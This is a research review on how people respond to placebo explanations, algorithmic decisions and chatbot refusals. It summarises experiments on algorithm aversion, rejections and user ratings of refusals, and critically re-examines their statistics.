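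Attempts to repeat Langer and colleagues' photocopier study have had mixed results. Folkes (1985, *Mindlessness or mindfulness*) ran three studies at photocopiers and did not reproduce the original pattern. People were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reasons. In a reply that Gelman quotes, Langer and colleagues said that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the one that made the study famous.

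Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, found only one published direct replication. It succeeded, with an empty reason raising compliance by 0.67 standard deviations, but its researchers had excluded 34 of 163 participants. Looser replications found smaller effects. Heino and colleagues also sent 280 Finnish vocational students daily reminders to wear an activity monitor, and half got messages that began with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". Students who got reasons wore the monitor no longer than the rest, and the trial was precise enough to rule out an effect larger than about 0.3 standard deviations. These reasons had some content, so the trial tested the effect of giving reasons in general.

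Even if the original finding is right, it applies only to small favours. It would suggest that a user might accept an empty reason when a system refuses to write a limerick, but would examine the reason more closely when it refuses a loan. The people at the photocopier were also deciding whether to grant a request, whereas a user who gets a refusal can only judge it.

### Empty explanations from software

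*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) is the most cited test of empty explanations in software. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got empty ones ("We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm") and ten got real ones about calories, nutritional values and the system's certainty.

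Two people in the group without explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the group given empty explanations and all ten in the group given real ones. Eight of the ten in the empty group also said the explanations made the algorithm more understandable, which is surprising given what those explanations contained. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

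All 30 participants had a background in IT, and with only ten people in each group, the researchers described the results without testing them statistically. One of the explanations meant to be empty also told users that the recommended meal would give them the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason adds nothing, but the claim about the result could have persuaded people to choose the salad. The four who chose it said they wanted the best possible result for the mother.

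*Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* (Ooge, Kato and Verbert) found no such effect among 37 students aged 13 to 18 who used Wiski, a website that recommended maths exercises. One group was told that Wiski had matched an exercise to their level, and saw how many attempts other students had needed. A second group read only that Wiski recommended the exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". A third got no explanation. Students given real explanations scored significantly higher on a combined measure of trust than both other groups. Those given empty explanations did not differ significantly in trust from those given none, and they gave the lowest median ratings of the website's competence and integrity. Each group had only 12 or 13 students, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

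*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that most explanations make users more satisfied, whatever their quality. In the study, online workers solved chess puzzles with a computer assistant that recommended moves. One group got no explanations, another got empty ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got useful ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", meaning that the pawn attacks both pieces at once. Everyone then solved new puzzles without help.

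The results don't support the argument. Among the 96 people who answered the survey, satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups, and the researchers acknowledge that empty explanations were no more satisfying than none. They suspect that explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. The useful explanations did teach something, since people who received them scored higher on the new puzzles than people who received empty ones (p = .02). But this comparison leaves out many attempts that were unfinished, slow or full of mistakes, and people who received useful explanations did not score significantly higher than people who received none. The study's clearest lesson is that a developer who relied on the survey would not have known which explanations were helping, because users did not rate the useful ones as more explanatory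 than the empty ones.

Trusting a system is also different from following its recommendations. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them an AI's predictions, which were right half the time. Half of the participants also saw a "bogus explanation" for each prediction, which the researchers made by picking a random line of the lyrics and having ChatGPT write a plausible argument around it. Unlike an empty explanation, a bogus one contains plenty of information, but none of it relates to how the system reached its answer.

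Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations changed at least one answer to match the AI's, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none. A difference of three people could easily be chance. The group with explanations had also done better on the songs before seeing any predictions, and had taken longer over them, so its members may have had more reason to stick to their answers. Yet this group reported slightly more trust in the AI, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Only 31 people answered those questions, and both medians indicate distrust. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) similarly found that staff who drew up nurses' rotas welcomed explanations of an AI's recommendations but did not accept significantly more of the recommendations.

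Bogus explanations may be more persuasive to people who know less. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people gave up their first choice for an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a written explanation, people with no experience of AI switched 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. Most of Spillner's participants had some familiarity with AI. Knowledge of the subject also matters. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who already knew the answer to a problem judged the AI's answer most accurately when they saw no explanation, whereas people who couldn't solve the problem did better with one. The woman with the headache can't work out for herself how two medicines interact, as she could form her own view of a song by listening to it.

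All of these experiments tested how people respond to reasons from software that gave advice or recommendations. People may be less forgiving when the reason comes with a refusal.

### Why a study needs two comparison groups

Most studies of AI explanations compare people who get an explanation with people who get none, according to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018). People may respond to what the explanation tells them or simply like being given one, and this comparison does not separate the two effects. To separate them, researchers can add a group that gets an empty explanation, like the placebo in a drug trial. Comparing this group with the group that gets no explanation shows the effect of being given something that looks like a reason, and comparing it with the group that gets a real explanation shows what the content adds.

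Without the group given an empty explanation, Eiband and colleagues would have seen trust in the nutrition app rise from two people in ten to all ten, and would naturally have credited the information about calories and certainty. But nine in ten people in that group also trusted the app, which suggests that the information contributed very little. In the maths study, by contrast, the empty explanation achieved nothing, so the content seems to account for the whole effect.

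The group with no explanation is still necessary, because an empty explanation can reduce people's trust. If Ooge and colleagues had compared only real and empty explanations, they could not have told whether the real ones had raised the students' trust or the empty ones had lowered it. They cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which meaningless explanations made an image-recognition system seem less accurate.

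Writing a good placebo is difficult, as the nutrition app's promise of "the best result" shows. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) solved part of the problem by reusing real explanations. Participants judged how large an AI's error was in a particular case, and some saw an explanation that a language model had written for a different case, so the style and vocabulary were right but the content was wrong. Participants were correct 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the mismatched one, differences well within chance. Average confidence rose from 3.81 with no explanation to 3.95 with the real one (p = .002) and 3.90 with the mismatched one (p = .051). The real and mismatched explanations did not differ significantly. It seems that an explanation of the wrong case may raise confidence nearly as much as the real one. If the researchers had compared only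 real explanations with none, they could have concluded that good explanations make people more confident.

In a study of refusals, people who get no explanation may supply their own. If the woman has already decided that ibuprofen is dangerous for her, an official explanation that mentions safety may not change her rating, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that explanations don't matter. Asking everyone why they think the system refused would reveal the reasons they had supplied, provided the question came after the rating so that it didn't prompt people to invent a reason before they rated.

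Some real refusals are close to placebo explanations, such as the few in Li and colleagues' tests that cited the model's rules. A user who reads only that her request is against the guidelines learns that a rule exists, but not what it is or whether the model applied it correctly.

### When the guess is hostile

The reasons people supply can also reflect badly on the system. In research published in 2018, Sarah Myers West studied people who had reported to the website OnlineCensorship.org that a social media platform had removed their posts or suspended their accounts. Many did not know why, and they formed their own theories. Some suspected other users had reported them, and some believed the company was biased against their politics. People who report a removal to a website about censorship are likely to be angrier than most, so their answers can't show how common such theories are.

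In a 2019 study, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after one of their posts had been removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand why it had happened, and 29% expressed some frustration. Volunteer moderators and automated tools both remove posts on Reddit, so these were not purely reactions to AI. But the survey is unusual in asking people about a real decision against them soon after it happened. It suggests that many people never find a satisfying reason, since those who did not understand the removal knew they lacked an explanation and still had not come up with one hours later.

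Whether people assume a system is competent may partly explain why these users reacted differently from the people who excused the mood meter. Someone who thinks a platform works well will look for her own mistake, while someone who already distrusts it will look for a motive. Schmude and colleagues found a similar divide among 24 people who asked questions about either an algorithm that predicts job seekers' prospects or a health-monitoring wristband for older people. Participants who saw high risks in a system wanted to know why anyone was introducing it, whereas those who saw low risks asked how it worked. What people stand to lose probably matters too. They lose nothing when a mood meter misreads them, but a removed post may be something they cared about and wanted others to see.

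Users who think a removal was hostile are more likely to complain, which gives the platform a chance to find a mistake. But the complaint may name the wrong cause. If a filter misreads a harmless word and the user alleges political bias, staff who look for bias will find none and may dismiss a justified complaint. Users who suspect bias may also complain about removals that followed the rules, which gives staff more complaints to sort through.

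An empty explanation might prevent some of this suspicion, but perhaps only if it seems to come from a person. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a follow-up to the chess study, describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues on decisions to remove content, in which empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. It also describes an experiment in which empty explanations reduced people's uncertainty and increased their trust only if they thought the explanations came from a human rather than a machine.

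## Whether a no from a machine is judged differently from a no from a person

People may judge the same decision differently depending on whether a person or a machine made it, as the experiment on content moderators suggests. If people trust machines more, the woman with the headache might accept a refusal from a chatbot that she would have questioned from a pharmacist. If they trust machines less, wrong refusals by AI systems should draw plenty of complaints. Psychologists have found evidence of both tendencies, but much of it comes from studies of advice, which people are free to ignore. In the few studies of outright rejections, people disliked a no from a machine at least as much as one from a person.

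### Losing faith in an algorithm that errs

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, traced it to seeing the algorithm make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real MBA students had done, using information from their applications. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw their own errors, some saw the model's forecasts and errors, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

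Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by relying on the model, compared with $1.38 by relying on themselves. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. The table shows how much confidence each group later expressed in the model and in themselves, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
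| Neither set of forecasts | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Only their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Only the model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's mistakes lowered participants' confidence in it by about half a point. Their own mistakes were larger on average, but seeing those did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were still less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. The size of this effect varied a good deal. The published test results imply a correlation of 0.38 in the first study between having seen both forecasters and rejecting the model, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in two studies where people forecast how US states ranked for airline passengers. Among only the participants who saw the model do better, the effect was not significant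 in the smaller airline study (p = .11), but it was in a repeat with 1,036 people (p = .002).

These participants learned the right answer after every practice forecast, but a user who gets an unexplained refusal usually doesn't find out whether it was right. Unless the woman asks a pharmacist, she won't know whether the chatbot was wrong, so she may never have the experience that made Dietvorst's participants lose confidence. A system that refuses wrongly without giving reasons could therefore keep a reputation it would lose if people could see its errors.

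### Giving more weight to the same advice

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference. The title is their term for people's tendency to rely more on advice when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone was advised 163 pounds, which was within a pound of the truth. Half read that this was the average guess of earlier participants, and half that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm.

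The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), people gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore have moved to 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with advice from people. The results were similar when people forecast how songs would rank in the charts (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

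The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues gave people no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy, and Dietvorst's participants also had more confidence in the model than in themselves if they had not seen it err. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task from the 2015 paper without the feedback. When participants could bet on either the algorithm or another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own forecast. Much apparent distrust of machines may therefore be people's high opinion of their own judgement.

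Even so, participants moved less than halfway towards the algorithm's advice, giving more weight to their own first guess. The human advisers were also ordinary participants, whereas without an algorithm, a loan applicant might deal with a trained loan officer. Logg and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation to have an operation more often than a computer's.

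How much people know about a subject also affects whose advice they take, though not consistently. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals on forecasts that included two geopolitical questions. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. But in seven studies in Gizem Yalcin's dissertation, *Consumers in the Age of AI* (2022), people who considered themselves knowledgeable valued an algorithm's recommendations more than a human expert's.

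### What the meta-analyses add

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from 136 studies that compared how people responded to an AI and to a human in the same role. The studies had more than 119,000 participants. On average, people responded 0.15 standard deviations less favourably to the AI (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.22). With a gap that small, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be better than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 54% of the time.

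Individual results varied widely around that average, from 2.04 standard deviations against the AI to 1.53 in its favour, and chance explains very little of this spread. People responded more favourably, by 0.48 standard deviations, when they thought the AI was more capable than humans at the task. They responded less favourably when the task involved moral judgement (by 0.20) or sensitive personal information (by 0.23). Later studies also found less reluctance to accept AI.

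A second meta-analysis covers 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan (2025). MIT's *How we really judge AI* presents it as an attempt to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 papers. The researchers propose that people prefer AI if they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for it to consider their individual circumstances. If either condition fails, people prefer a human, by half a standard deviation on average. This would explain why people readily use AI to forecast stock prices but may not want it to diagnose skin cancer, even if it is more accurate than a doctor.

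On this account, the people most affected by refusals should be among the least inclined to defer to a machine. Someone turned down for a loan probably thinks the bank should have considered her particular circumstances. The answer to the woman's question likewise depends on which tablets she takes and how well they control her blood pressure.

### Advice and imposed decisions

None of this shows directly how people react to a refusal. In the founding experiments, participants chose whether to use a forecast or whose forecast to bet on, and none of them was refused anything. Demirdag (2022), in *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions*, notes that earlier research on algorithm aversion had mostly studied forecasts and recommendations and neglected decisions that algorithms make on people's behalf.

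The balance has since changed. Just over half of the results that Li, Lai and Wang collected concern AI that acts with little or no human intervention. People responded 0.34 standard deviations less favourably to these systems than to AI that only gave advice. But the researchers measured acceptance, defined as a favourable attitude to AI in place of a human, or a willingness to use it. An applicant may strongly object to an algorithm deciding on her loan and still think its rejection was correct.

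People seem to care about keeping control whether a machine or a person makes the decision. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, ran three experiments with a total of 841 people. In one, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose between an algorithm and a human expert. Each either gave advice that the investor could reject or made the decision and moved the money automatically. Each also promised a return of either 3% or 21%. Averaged across these conditions, people preferred the human very slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .13). Across the three experiments, people valued both control and better results, but weighed them differently for decisions about money and dating.

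Research on advice is still relevant if the woman takes the chatbot's refusal as a hint of danger. She can then weigh the hint as she would weigh advice, and research on algorithm appreciation suggests she might take it more seriously from a chatbot than from a stranger. A loan rejection gives the applicant a similar hint about her finances, but she has a reason to resist it because it reflects badly on her.

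### Accepted or rejected by an algorithm

*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) compared how people reacted to acceptances and rejections that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a person, when they had no say in which one decided. The published paper contains ten studies, according to Knowledge at Wharton. People were happier when a person accepted them than when an algorithm did, but they were about equally unhappy when either rejected them. Managers had feared the reverse, that customers would resent algorithms most when the decision went against them.

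The researchers explain this with attribution theory, which concerns how people decide what caused an event. People like to take credit for good outcomes and blame bad ones on something outside themselves. An applicant accepted by a club secretary can tell herself that the secretary saw her qualities. She finds it harder to believe this of an algorithm, so the acceptance pleases her less. After a rejection, she wants to blame something other than herself, and both the secretary and the algorithm are easy to blame. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, says that people use different strategies to blame each of them.

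In one of the studies, people applied to a country club and were all accepted. They felt better about the club if a person called Sam had reviewed their application than if a robot had. They felt about as good when the reviewer was an algorithm with Sam's name and a cartoon face as when it was the real Sam. This fits the theory, since a compliment from something that resembles a person is easier to take personally. But across the studies that Li, Lai and Wang collected, AI that resembled a human got less favourable responses than AI that did not, so a human face may help mainly with good news.

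The result for rejections is only weak evidence against deference to algorithms. If people deferred to algorithms, they should have been less unhappy when an algorithm rejected them than when a person did. They weren't, but two opposite reactions could have cancelled out. Some applicants may have thought the algorithm was probably right, while others resented being judged by a machine. The paper's abstract is also more cautious than Puntoni's description. It reports that the difference between algorithms and people is smaller for rejections, not that there is none.

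Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues (2025) did find a difference in *AI Service Rejection and its Impact on Customer Satisfaction*. In three experiments, presented at a marketing conference, people whose applications for a service had failed were generally less satisfied if an AI rather than a person had made the decision, because they blamed the AI more. The findings may differ because Yalcin and colleagues asked how people felt about the country club in their study, while Sarantopoulos and colleagues measured satisfaction. A rejected applicant could be angrier about an algorithm's decision without thinking any worse of the organization that used it.

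The difference disappeared when people thought the rejection rested on moral grounds, and they were about as dissatisfied with the AI as with the human. This could be because people blame an AI less when it appeals to a moral rule, or because they resent a human more for passing moral judgement on them. Most chatbot refusals of harmful requests appeal to ethics or harm, so if the finding carries over to chatbots, users should resent these refusals about as much as a person's.

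Sarantopoulos and colleagues also compared two kinds of explanation. A purpose explanation (they call it "teleological") describes what a decision rule is for, and a mechanistic one describes how the system reached its decision. Purpose explanations did more to reduce dissatisfaction with AI rejections. For example, a bank might write that its lending rules protect customers from debts they can't repay. That would be true even if the system had misread the applicant's income, so the explanation could calm someone with a good case for complaining without helping her find the mistake.

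In Demirdag's studies, people were also less satisfied with algorithmic decisions than with human ones. Participants saw the algorithm's reasoning as more opaque and therefore trusted it less. They were more satisfied when they could find out which information about them had gone into the decision. This kind of explanation is more useful for catching errors, since an applicant can point out that the listed income is wrong. In four further studies, people thought algorithmic decisions were less biased than human ones but still trusted them less. This counts against the idea that people defer to a machine simply because they believe it is impartial.

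### When a machine's bad news goes down better

In experiments published in 2023, Aaron Garvey, TaeWoo Kim and Adam Duhachek found that customers were more likely to accept a disappointing offer, such as a price worse than they expected, from an AI than from a human. When the offer was better than expected, customers responded more favourably to a human. The researchers attribute this to people seeing weaker intentions behind an AI's offer, so that the AI doesn't seem greedy when the price is high or generous when it is low.

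A disappointing offer differs from a rejection because the customer can still accept it. The proposed mechanism also differs from deference, since a customer can think that the AI has no selfish motive without believing that its price is fair. And people can suspect the company behind the AI instead. For instance, some of the people whose social media posts disappeared suspected the platform of political bias.

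People can also prefer an algorithm as decision-maker and then like its decisions less. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Ruled by Robots* (Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan, Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2022), participants earned money through three tasks that depended on luck, effort and talent. They were then paired up, and chose whether an algorithm or another person should divide each pair's total earnings between them. More than 60% chose the algorithm, and worries about human bias did not explain the choice. Yet participants later rated the decisions made by humans more favourably.

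Participants judged a decision mainly by how much money they got and whether the division followed some principle of fairness, even if it wasn't their own. Someone who believed in rewarding effort would tolerate an equal split, but participants reacted strongly against divisions that fitted no principle. This tolerance could let a wrong decision pass unnoticed. If people accept any result for which they can find a principle, a mistaken division that happens to look like an equal split would seem fair to them.

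Whether the answer is yes or no may matter more than who gives it. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, presented 929 people with decisions by AI systems that distributed resources. They varied whether the result was favourable and how much the system revealed about its workings. A favourable result was the strongest single predictor of whether people thought the decision fair, trusted the system and accepted the decision. The amount of information had no overall effect. The study did not include human decision-makers, so it can't show whether people would have reacted differently to the same bad news from a person, but it suggests that for most people, accepting an AI's decision depends on what it means for them.

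### Two dollars less from an algorithm

Most of these experiments used imagined applications or small laboratory tasks. A field experiment that began in February 2023 came closer to an ordinary working relationship. Researchers recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid tasks, and 1,502 of them completed all three stages.

The workers first answered a survey that asked, among other things, about using algorithms for public decisions such as granting parole and allocating food stamps. They also learned about two possible follow-up jobs, one paying $1 and the other $3. A few days later, some heard that they had the better-paid job, and the rest heard that they were less suitable and would get the $1 job. The message attributed the decision either to an algorithm or to a named member of staff. The researchers had actually assigned the jobs at random,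 and the work was the same. Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer asked the workers again about algorithms in public decisions.

Workers' views on these policies did not differ detectably between those assigned by an algorithm and those assigned by a person, whether or not they got the job they wanted. Most of the algorithm group had noticed who made the decision, since 73% correctly recalled it later. Workers assigned by an algorithm were less satisfied with their assignment (p < .001) and put less effort into the job (p < .05) than those assigned by a person. The reported differences are for workers in general, so they don't isolate the effect of a rejection.

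Reading about AI changed people's views on using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, but barely changed their views on parole. The workers' job was to classify experts' comments, and the researchers varied whether these were favourable to AI, unfavourable, or about fashion. Workers who read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI for building enforcement than those who read about fashion, and those who read unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely.

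The workers may not have seen any link between losing $2 and how a government should allocate food stamps. They also experienced only a single decision, and only 15% of the participants were familiar with ChatGPT, which was then new. Frequent chatbot users might react differently. If the result holds more widely, general surveys of attitudes to AI would be a poor way to detect wrong refusals, because people can resent a particular decision without becoming more opposed to AI.

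Workers could leave feedback on the decision, and 36% did. Most of those who did had missed out on the better job, and many of them objected. Some wrote that an algorithm couldn't know them personally or was probably faulty. Workers whom a named employee had passed over wrote that the employee had no idea what they could do. As attribution theory would predict, both groups blamed the decision-maker, and they did so in very similar ways.

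### Deference and blame

Suppose an algorithm rejects a woman's loan application. She might defer to it, thinking, "It has seen thousands of applications, so it must be right." She might protect her opinion of herself by blaming the machine, thinking, "A computer can't understand my situation." Or she might rationalize the rejection by deciding that she didn't need the money anyway. She is most likely to complain if she blames the machine, while the other two reactions give her reasons to keep quiet.

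The studies of rejections provide more evidence of blame than of deference. Yalcin and colleagues found that people blamed whoever or whatever had rejected them, and Sarantopoulos and colleagues found that they blamed an AI more. Neither team found that people thought better of a rejection because a machine had made it. Garvey and colleagues came closest, but they attributed their result to the absence of selfish motives rather than to any belief that the machine knew best. The best evidence for deference is still the research on advice, in which people gave an algorithm extra weight, though less than they gave their own judgement.

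Satisfaction is a poor measure of deference, because an applicant can be unhappy about a rejection she believes is correct or unmoved by one she knows is wrong. To detect deference, researchers would have to ask people whether the decision was right and compare their answers when a machine and a person gave the same reasons. Staff who review an AI's rejections can be asked the same question, but they have not been denied a loan and have no need to protect their self-regard.

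People who blame the algorithm to feel better about themselves will do so whether or not it applied the rules correctly, so blame also doesn't mean that someone has spotted a mistake.

The balance between blame and deference may be different for chatbots. Rejecting a loan or club application judges the applicant, which gives her a strong reason to find fault with whoever made the decision. When a chatbot won't discuss ibuprofen, the woman's self-regard is hardly at stake because only her question has been rejected. She therefore has less need to blame the chatbot and may be more willing to assume that it knows something she doesn't. If so, studies of rejected applicants would underestimate how often chatbot users defer. But a refusal that implies she has bad intentions does judge her, and she might then defend herself as rejected applicants do.

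## How users rate chatbot refusals

If users often deferred to a chatbot's refusals, or talked themselves into accepting them, some of that acceptance should appear in their ratings. In three large studies, people judged refusals alongside ordinary answers, and the refusals did badly in all three. These studies test whether people approve of a refusal and record their approval. They also contain evidence of the opposite distortion, in which people mark down correct refusals. The figures in one study suggest the opposite of rationalization, even though it reports that users' sense of what is appropriate follows what the chatbot did.

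### Correct answers, invented answers and refusals

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 Americans rated an AI's replies to 18 general questions, such as whether lawyers may lie for their clients and whether to wash chicken before cooking it. Some replies were correct. Others were believable but false, which the researchers produced by having a model change important facts in a correct answer. The rest were refusals that read "I'm unable to answer that question." One group of participants got no refusals, two groups got two each, and two groups got four each. In half of the groups with refusals, the AI also gave a reason, either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

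| Group | Correct answers | Invented answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

With an average of 1.23, no more than about 8% of the ratings could have been a 4 or a 5, even if every other rating was the lowest possible.

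The researchers emphasize that participants preferred invented answers to refusals despite rating them as less accurate than correct ones. But the difference in perceived accuracy was modest, at about 3.1 versus 3.9 out of 5. Participants seem to have half believed many of the false answers, and people who believe an answer have good reason to be satisfied with it. Testing whether people prefer a falsehood they have spotted to a refusal would require looking only at the false answers they rated as inaccurate. The result is still a clear case of the opposite distortion, because an AI that declined to answer when it didn't know would have been rated lower than one that made something up.

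Giving a reason raised satisfaction with rare refusals by 0.68 points (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.90). For frequent refusals the gain was only 0.18 points, which could be chance (p = .11). Nahar and colleagues conclude that a reason can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for refusing too often. Repetition might also explain the difference, since participants who got four refusals read each of the two stock reasons twice. The reasons were fictitious. The researchers had assigned them and no AI had searched for anything, so the reasons raised satisfaction without describing any actual decision. Because no group got empty explanations, the study can't show whether the content of the reason mattered or whether any reason would have worked.

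Participants didn't rate answers as more accurate when they came from a system that sometimes refused. Average accuracy ratings for the same type of answer never differed by more than 0.12 points between any two groups. A user could take an occasional refusal as a sign of prudence and infer that the system is fairly sure when it does answer, but participants didn't think a system that refused was more confident in its other answers. They did think the AI was much less confident when it refused (by about 46 percentage points), so they apparently took each refusal as a sign of uncertainty about that question alone.

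This counts against the idea that users see refusals as prudent, but the AI in this experiment was unlikely to be seen as prudent, because half of its answers were false and participants could partly tell. A chatbot that was nearly always right and occasionally refused might earn more trust. People can also think a refusal wise without drawing any conclusion about the chatbot's other answers. The woman with the headache decides that her question about ibuprofen was unsafe, but she needn't change her opinion of what the chatbot says on other subjects.

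At the end, participants rated the AI as a whole on 13 items, including how competent, likable and trustworthy it was. These ratings didn't differ between the groups, so people strongly disliked individual refusals without thinking worse of the system. The exception was people with a high "need for cognitive closure" (a desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity), who rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did.

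### Five ways of answering a suspicious request

The refusals in that experiment concerned a lack of knowledge, at least when the AI gave a reason. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied refusals of requests that might be harmful. Each of 480 Americans rated eight replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Participants picked topics from a list, then read a neutral question along with a motive to imagine having. For example, someone who asked how to make fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip, or might be planning a crime in a remote area and want to burn the evidence. The reply, which GPT-4o had written in advance, took one of five forms:

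- Full compliance answers the question in detail.
- Partial compliance gives a vague, general answer without mentioning that it leaves anything out.
- An explained refusal declines and gives a reason.
- A redirection declines and offers related information.
- A direct refusal declines and stops there.

Joel Wester and colleagues compared styles of denial in 2024. According to Nahar and colleagues' summary, people found brief denials without a reason more frustrating than informative ones, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. Zheng and colleagues adapted their three styles of open refusal from Wester's study and added partial compliance.

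Satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 5.5 for full compliance, 4.1 for partial compliance, 2.8 for both explained refusals and redirections, and 2.1 for direct refusals. People preferred full answers even when they were imagining a malicious motive, which the researchers find concerning. The harmless content makes this less alarming. The questions covered topics such as how vaccines work and the benefits of a balanced diet, and the researchers checked that no reply contained anything harmful. The chatbot supposedly saw only the question, not the motive, so under most companies' rules it should have answered.

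### Did the refusal change what people called appropriate?

After each reply, participants also rated how ethically appropriate it was. The style of the reply explained about 22% of the variation in these ratings, and the motive explained 0.04%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that what models do strongly shapes what users believe models should do. This resembles the step in system justification theory from "this is how things are" to "this is how things should be". If it were the same process, people who got a refusal would come to think the chatbot should have refused.

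Given the direction of the effect, this cannot describe the average participant. Adding up the regression terms in the paper's appendix gives the approximate average rating, again from 1 to 7, for each combination of reply and motive.

| Reply | Harmless motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Explained refusal | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Redirection | 4.1 | 4.4 |
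| Direct refusal | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Every kind of refusal scored lower than answers did, and a direct refusal of someone with a harmless motive scored well below 4, the midpoint of the scale. This suggests that people did not tend to approve of whatever the chatbot did.

Motive also mattered more than one would guess from the 0.04% figure. People rated a direct refusal about 1.1 points more appropriate when they imagined a malicious purpose, and a full answer slightly less appropriate. These shifts partly cancel out in an average over all replies. The regression that produced the 0.04% also has a separate term for whether the reply suited the motive, and that term accounts for much of the motive's effect.

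The same sums also contradict the paper's claim that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones. Satisfaction with a direct refusal is about 2.4 for malicious motives and about 1.7 for harmless ones. The paper's claim is based on individual terms in the regression. But in this design, the reply and the motive together determine whether they suit each other, so the individual terms mean little until they are added together.

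The wording of the question is also a problem. Participants rated how well the reply they saw balanced being helpful with avoiding harm, which is different from judging what the chatbot should have done. They also answered a question about how far the chatbot should have complied or refused, but the published regressions use those answers only to predict other ratings. Using them as the outcome would come closer to testing the researchers' conclusion.

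Rationalization may still have raised these low scores, for example by lifting approval of a refusal from 2.5 to 3.1. Nothing in the results suggests this, but the study can't rule it out because nobody recorded what participants thought the chatbot should do before they saw its reply. The simpler explanation for approval of the full answers is that participants saw nothing wrong with telling anyone, even an arsonist, how to make fire without matches. They could also have rationalized those answers, deciding that it was fine to help an arsonist because the chatbot had done so.

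Participants who took the refusal as a hint of danger should also have found it more appropriate. Some may have done so, but they were too few, or too weakly persuaded, to offset everyone else's dislike. Participants also needed hints less than real users do, since the researchers had told them the motive.

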